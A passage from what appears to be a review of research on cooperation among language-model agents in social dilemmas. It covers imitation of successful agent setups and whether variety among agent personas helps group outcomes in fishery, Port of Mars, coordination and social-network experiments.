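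Copying within a single group therefore made success less likely. At a risk of 90%, populations of six would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone picked the model at random, whereas populations of 30 would always reach it. At a risk of 10%, missing the target does players little harm, and Qwen won at both population sizes. Its groups earned 19.5 units per player, far below the 36 that players could expect if nobody contributed. Grok, a generous model, almost vanished from populations of both sizes because it earned less than the other players in its groups.

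These results depend on the selection strength, β, and on which models compete. Huynh and colleagues used β = 1 with unscaled payoffs, so a payoff lead of a few units almost guarantees copying. With β = 0.1, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led the population of six at medium and high risk. It also led the population of 30 at these risks when the researchers removed Gemini.

Changing group size in a fixed population also changes the number of groups, and cooperation can rise or fall as a result. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* kept a theoretical population at 120 while varying how it was divided. Dividing it into groups increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was low, reduced it when the benefit was intermediate and made no difference when it was high.

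### Whether users would copy by payoff

None of these studies observed people choosing instructions for their agents. In the 2026 experiment, Willis and colleagues assumed that users tell each other which model and attitude they use and roughly how satisfied they are. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to payoff. They present their results as a sign of possible risks rather than a forecast.

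The model's speed of change is especially unrealistic. At β = 1, about half the users who look at a peer with a different setup adopt that setup, even when the peer earns slightly less. Real users would probably switch less often. If users of selfish and cooperative agents were equally reluctant to switch, selfish agents would still spread, but more slowly.

The direction of change could depend on whom users compare themselves with. As the calculations for six and 30 agents show, a member who harms everyone still comes out ahead within its group if it harms the others slightly more than itself, so a user who sees only the other members of a shared project might copy the free-rider. Comparisons across groups can expose that harm, and a user who sees reports from many projects might copy members of the successful ones.

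The outcome also depends on whether people copy single agents or whole teams. A company might choose instructions for a whole team of agents and replace those of teams that do badly. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection when selected individually but stayed prosocial when selected as groups.

People may also alter what they copy, or have a model alter it. The way the model rewrites strategies can then change the population even if payoffs play no role. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), this complicates an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which new agents wrote strategies after receiving advice from the most successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, but the design could not separate the effect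 of selection from each model's rewriting bias. The market study therefore includes a comparison without selection. The same problem affects the simulation by Zeng and colleagues, where an agent rewrote its own description an average of 1.5 times per generation. It does not affect the 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues, because their program changed attitudes at random and drew strategies from fixed sets.

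Some users might also keep a cooperative agent on principle, whatever its payoff. In the strict-rule example with groups of four, cooperative agents do better than selfish ones once more than 30% of the population is Collective, so if that many users kept theirs on principle, everyone else could benefit from copying them. In groups of 64, these users would have to make up more than 95% of the population.

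## Whether variety among personas helps or harms the group

Imitation tends to make a population more uniform, because successful personas replace the others. The group loses something if variety is useful in itself, apart from its effect on how cooperative the members are on average.

### Average and spread

A group's average disposition is how cooperative its members are overall, and its spread is how much they differ. Most experiments with mixed groups change both at once. Suppose altruists always contribute and selfish agents never do. In a group of four selfish agents, the average chance of contributing is 0% and the spread is zero. Replacing two of them with altruists raises the average to 50% and the spread to its maximum. If the group then does better, the extra contributions may be the whole reason. Replacing the other two as well raises the average to 100% but returns the spread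 to zero.

A half-and-half group can outperform both all-selfish and all-cooperative groups even if variety itself doesn't help. Its average disposition may suit the game, as in the collective-risk dilemma, where groups did best when about half of their members were Collective. To isolate the effect of variety, an experimenter has to compare the mixed group with a uniform group whose members all have the mixed group's average disposition.

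Such a uniform group is hard to create with prompts. An agent with a "moderately selfish" persona will not necessarily contribute half the time, so the experimenter needs to measure how often each persona cooperates and match the groups on those rates instead of on the personas' labels. All members should also run on the same model, so that only their personas differ.

### Four players with the same average

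The table compares three hypothetical groups of four players who decide independently whether to contribute. In each group, two players contribute on average. The table shows how often each group meets a threshold, and its total earnings per round in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

| Each player's chance of contributing | Meets a threshold of two | Meets a threshold of three | Average total, public goods |
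|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 75%, 75%, 25%, 25% | 73% | 27% | 6 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 69% | 31% | 6 |

Two sure contributors and two sure free-riders always meet a threshold of two and never meet a threshold of three. Four players who contribute half the time sometimes miss the lower threshold and sometimes reach the higher one. The reason is that spread makes the number of contributors more predictable. If player *i* contributes with probability $p_i$ and the average probability is $\bar p$, the variance of the number of contributors is

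$$\operatorname{Var}(n_c) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The last term measures how much the players differ, and the larger it is, the less the number of contributors varies from round to round. Less variation helps a group whose average number of contributors meets the threshold, but it harms a group whose average falls short, because that group succeeds only in rounds when more players than usual contribute.

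The difference in welfare can be large. In the collective-risk dilemma with a benefit of 2 per player and a threshold of two, the two sure contributors and two free-riders earn 10 units in total per round, while the four half-time contributors average 7.5. When the threshold is three, the mixed group earns 2 units and the half-time contributors average 4.5. In a group of 64 with a threshold of 32, 32 sure contributors always succeed, while 64 half-time contributors succeed in 55% of rounds.

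In the public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the total, so variation in how often agents contribute doesn't change the group's average earnings, but it does change how those earnings are divided. In a group with two agents who always contribute and two who never do, the contributors earn 1 unit each per round and the free-riders earn 2. Four agents who each contribute half the time average 1.5 units each.

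These players ignore one another, but among conditional cooperators, variety can determine whether cooperation starts. Suppose each player in a group of four cooperates if enough of the other three cooperated in the previous round. The players in a varied group require 0, 1, 2 and 3 others to have cooperated, and the players in a more uniform group require 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the average is 1.5 in both groups.

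If nobody cooperates at first, the more uniform group never starts cooperating. In the varied group, the player who needs no other cooperators starts in the first round, the player who needs one joins in the second, and all four cooperate by the fourth.

Cooperation is also easier to disrupt in the varied group. Suppose all four players cooperate and a permanent defector then replaces one of them. In the more uniform group, the other three keep cooperating no matter which member is replaced. In the varied group, replacing the player who cooperates regardless of the others ends all cooperation. The player who needs three other cooperators stops first, then the one who needs two, then the one who needs one.

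### Mixed fishing groups in rich and harsh environments

Gupta and colleagues compared all-altruistic, all-selfish and evenly mixed groups of ten in their fishery, first with simple rule-based agents and then with language models. Fish stocks recovered slowly in the harsh environment (a growth rate of 0.2) and quickly in the rich one (0.6).

Each rule-based agent consists of a few numbers, including its fishing effort, the largest catch it considers acceptable, and its readiness to punish. The program drew fishing effort between 0.2 and 0.5 for altruists and between 0.7 and 1 for selfish agents. Agents occasionally copy one another's strategies under the Fermi rule.

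Gupta and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups survived longest because they spared the fish. In the rich environment, altruists sometimes caught too little to feed themselves, selfish groups did better, and mixed groups did best. They attribute the mixed groups' success to greater initial variety, which gives agents more strategies to choose from when they imitate each other.

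Average effort could explain the same result. It was about 0.35 in altruistic groups, 0.85 in selfish groups and 0.6 in mixed groups, and the experiment had no uniform group that averaged 0.6. An effort of 0.6 may simply suit the rich environment. When language models later fished there, DeepSeek-R1 agents proposed 0.6 by round 10 and still proposed 0.6 to 0.65 at the end. GPT-4o agents gradually lowered their proposals to the same level.

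The catch formula also limits how variety could help. An agent with effort $e_i$ catches

$$h_i = \alpha e_i R$$

where *R* is the current stock and α is the same for everyone. The total catch therefore depends only on the sum of the efforts. If nobody changed strategy or punished anyone, two groups with the same average effort would leave exactly the same number of fish. The varied group could only do worse on survival time, because its least active members would catch less and starve sooner, and the count stops at the first death. Any benefit of variety has to come from agents changing what they do, or from punishment.

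The groups also differ in how readily they punish. Gupta and colleagues write that their altruists punish more, but their parameter table sets the probability of punishing at 0.1 or less for altruists and at 0.4 to 0.5 for selfish agents. Whichever is correct, mixing the two types changes the average readiness to punish as well as the average effort.

With language models, mixed groups no longer consistently did best in the rich environment. The researchers tested seven models, running each combination of model, composition and environment ten times, with up to 50 rounds per run. They calculated how much of the variation in survival time each factor explained. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

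| Factor | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Composition | 2%* | 2% |
| Combination of model and composition | 11% | 4%* |

In the harsh environment, altruistic groups survived longer than other groups when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, but groups running on smaller models collapsed early whatever their composition. In the rich environment, composition mattered on average, but much less than the choice of model.

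Gupta and colleagues say their results differ from the rule-based ones because language-model agents tend to stay close to their initial norm. These agents adjust only by responding to new information in the prompt (in-context learning), so a mixed group has no effective way to select among its different norms.

This explanation fits the smaller models better than the larger ones. In the rich environment, groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents typically lasted around 30 rounds, almost regardless of their initial norms. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started selfish, so their agents must have largely stopped following the instruction to take as much as possible.

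Another experiment supports the idea that imitation worked poorly among these agents. The researchers removed either the information about successful peers or the vote on a shared norm. Groups that could vote but not learn from peers survived 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could learn from peers but not vote. The average over all conditions was 21.0. Agreeing on one rule for everybody seems to have helped more than learning from the most successful members.

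### Five orientations in a Martian settlement

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* put players with very different orientations into one group to play Port of Mars, a collective-risk game about a settlement. The condition of the settlement's infrastructure, called "system health", starts at 100 points and falls by 25 every round. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. Each player has 10 units of time per round, which they can spend on restoring system health, at one point per unit, or on resources that earn them points. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn them points but damage the settlement.

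All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with social value orientations of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. The settlement survived all nine rounds in 81% of games. The table compares the most competitive player with the most altruistic one.

| | −15° | 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Time invested in the settlement per round | 3 | 7 |
| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |
| Average points | 10 | 4 |

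The altruistic player invested more than twice as much in the settlement and earned less than half as many points. Without events or dirty cards, nine rounds of wear remove 225 points of health, so the group has to restore more than 125 to survive. Five players who each invested 3 units per round would restore 135, which leaves almost no margin for accidents, while five who each invested 7 would restore 315. The group could survive with a competitive member because the others gave much more than an equal share of the minimum.

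The settlement tended to fail in games where the players with the highest orientations invested less. The researchers take this as a sign that the group relied on them. Such a group is vulnerable because most of its safety margin depends on one or two members. But if the comparison uses total investment over a game, early collapse may also explain the lower investment, since it leaves players fewer rounds in which to invest.

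The experiment does not show that a varied group does better or worse than a uniform one. Health depends on the total time invested, whoever invests it, and the researchers did not test five players with the same moderate orientation. In further games, groups with orientations ranging from −30 to 60 degrees did worse on investment, points and equality. Extending the range downwards adds variety, but it also brings in more competitive players, who invest less.

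Results for the same five personas also depended on which one led the group. Averaged over the five leaders, the settlement survived in about 83% of games when everyone knew who the leader was, but in 67% when only the leader knew. It survived least often under the 30- and 60-degree leaders. The researchers suggest that selfish leaders urged others to invest while investing little themselves, whereas altruistic leaders already gave so much that they had little left to add. In the lake groups of Faulkner and colleagues, by contrast, altruistic leaders preserved the fish and competitive leaders did not.

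The model generated each of the players' planning meetings in a single call, and the prompt included every player's orientation. Players in this game may therefore have coordinated more easily than separate agents with private personas would.

### Trained agents with the same average orientation

McKee and colleagues come closer to separating average from spread in a social dilemma, although without language models. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. The two games, one with patches of apples and one with a river, closely resemble the orchard and river worlds of Guo and colleagues. An agent learned to maximise

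$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert \theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i \rvert$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward from the game, $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$ is its target orientation and $w$ is the weight of the penalty for missing that target. The actual angle $\theta_i$ is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own.

In uniform populations, all agents had the same target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In varied populations, the targets came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15 and 75 degrees and a standard deviation between 5.6 and 11.3 degrees. The five orientations in the Port of Mars group have a standard deviation of about 26 degrees, more than twice the largest used here.

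The next table gives the total reward and an equality score, which is 1 if everyone earns the same. Only the first two rows have the same average orientation.

| Population | Apple patches: reward | Apple patches: equality | River: reward | River: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
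| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Among populations averaging 45 degrees, variety made little difference. In the apple patches, the varied populations earned 98 more than the uniform ones, but their results had a standard deviation of 236, and there were only four uniform populations. In the river game, both kinds of population earned almost nothing.

The populations of pure altruists had a problem that variety might solve. An agent with a target of 90 degrees reaches it only if it earns nothing while others earn something, so the agents cannot all reach it at once. If one of five agents eats all the apples, the other four reach their target exactly and the eater misses its own by as much as possible. Similarly, in training, most agents worked for the others and a few collected the rewards, so total rewards were high but very unequally shared.

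In the river game, populations that varied around 75 degrees avoided this and earned more than three times as much as the pure altruists. However, an average of 75 degrees also gives agents more reason to feed themselves than pure altruism does. The researchers did not train a uniform population at 75 degrees, so either the lower average or the variety could explain the improvement.

McKee and colleagues also report that the median agent earned more in varied populations than in uniform ones, with 27.8 versus 15.8 in the apple patches and 14.4 versus 4.2 at the river. These figures combine results for all the averages they tested. A third of the uniform populations consisted of pure altruists, whose typical member earned very little, while none of the varied populations had an average above 75 degrees.

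The researchers' comparison of the varied populations with one another is more informative, because it includes different spreads around the same average. In the apple patches, a larger spread went with a slightly higher median reward when the average orientation was high (*p* = 0.030 for the interaction). They found no such effect at the river (*p* = 0.30).

Even this small benefit may not carry over to personas. McKee and colleagues argue that agents learn more flexible behaviour when they train with varied companions, but a persona prompt involves no training.

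### Variety outside social dilemmas

Two studies measure the effect of variety more directly, but neither uses a social dilemma. One examines coordination towards a shared goal, and the other examines polarisation and collective intelligence (here, how accurately a group answers factual questions).

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the only feedback was whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the size of the group.

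This task requires agents to behave differently from one another. If all ten follow the same rule, they all guess the same number, so the sum is always a multiple of ten. They can hit a target of 140 but not 137, where their sum will keep alternating between too high and too low.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents without personas, 200 with a different persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly. Another model rated how similar each pair of personas was, and Riedl calculated each group's diversity from these ratings. Diversity had no detectable effect on whether a group succeeded (*p* = 0.403) or how many rounds it needed (*p* = 0.877).

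This is a weak test because the groups were almost equally diverse. Each group's ten personas came from the same list of 20, and the diversity score averaged about 5.5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The biographies also described jobs, skills and tastes rather than how to choose a number.

With four other models, groups with personas succeeded more often than groups without them. Riedl ran 100 groups per condition.

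| Model | No personas | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% |

The increases for Gemini and Qwen would be unlikely to occur by chance. Riedl suggests that having personas matters more than which personas they are, because even arbitrary identities give agents a reason to behave differently from one another. Giving all ten agents the same persona would test whether the benefit comes from the differences between personas or just from adding a biography to the prompt.

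Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the average and the spread of agents' personality traits separately. His system, TraitMix, simulates a social network of 100 agents that post, reply and follow one another for 30 rounds. It draws each agent's Big Five traits from a normal distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. For the main test of variety, he kept the average of every trait at 0.5 and changed only the standard deviation.

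Changing the average of a trait can also change its spread, because the scale stops at 1. If the average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, more of the distribution would fall above 1, and cutting off that part reduces the spread. Bin Tareaf therefore also calculated the spread of the traits that the agents actually received.

The next table shows the results for societies running on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over eight runs. Agents gave their opinions privately on a scale from −3 to 3. The accuracy score is standardised, and higher is better.

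| Standard deviation of traits | Variance of opinions | Replies between opposing sides | Ties within the same side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 4% | 84% | −0.63 |
| 0.15 | 1.22 | 20% | 67% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 18% | 65% | 0.06 |

More varied societies disagreed more but were less divided into separate camps. In the most uniform societies, members largely agreed and rarely replied to anyone on the other side, partly because there were few dissenters to reply to. Nearly all of the increase in contact between the sides, and all of the gain in accuracy, occurred between low and moderate variety.

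Arithmetic partly explains the gain in accuracy. If a group's answer is the average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. For example, if the true value is 100, two agents who estimate 80 and 120 are each off by 20, but their average is exactly right. If both estimate 80, each is still off by 20, and so is their average. Bin Tareaf applied this rule to the logarithms of the estimates. Agents hardly changed their private estimates after discussion, so the varied societies did not become more accurate through agents learning from one another.

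The way errors cancel out when a group averages its estimates has limited relevance to social dilemmas. A generous member can make up for a selfish one if members can give extra, but a uniform group with the same average contribution would produce the same total. The generous member also has to give more to make up the difference, whereas nobody loses anything when two wrong estimates average out.

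Bin Tareaf found that changing the spread of personality traits had larger effects than changing the average of any one trait. For example, reducing the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.05 lowered the variance of opinions by about 0.8, while raising average agreeableness from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered it by about 0.5. But the change in spread applied to all five traits at once, while each change in average applied to only one.

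The effect of variety also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B societies, opinions varied more when personalities did, as with Llama, but the effect was weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B societies, the most uniform personalities left the variance of opinions almost unchanged, and the most varied ones lowered it slightly. Personas still affected the smaller model, since its questionnaire answers and opinions both changed strongly when Bin Tareaf changed the average traits.
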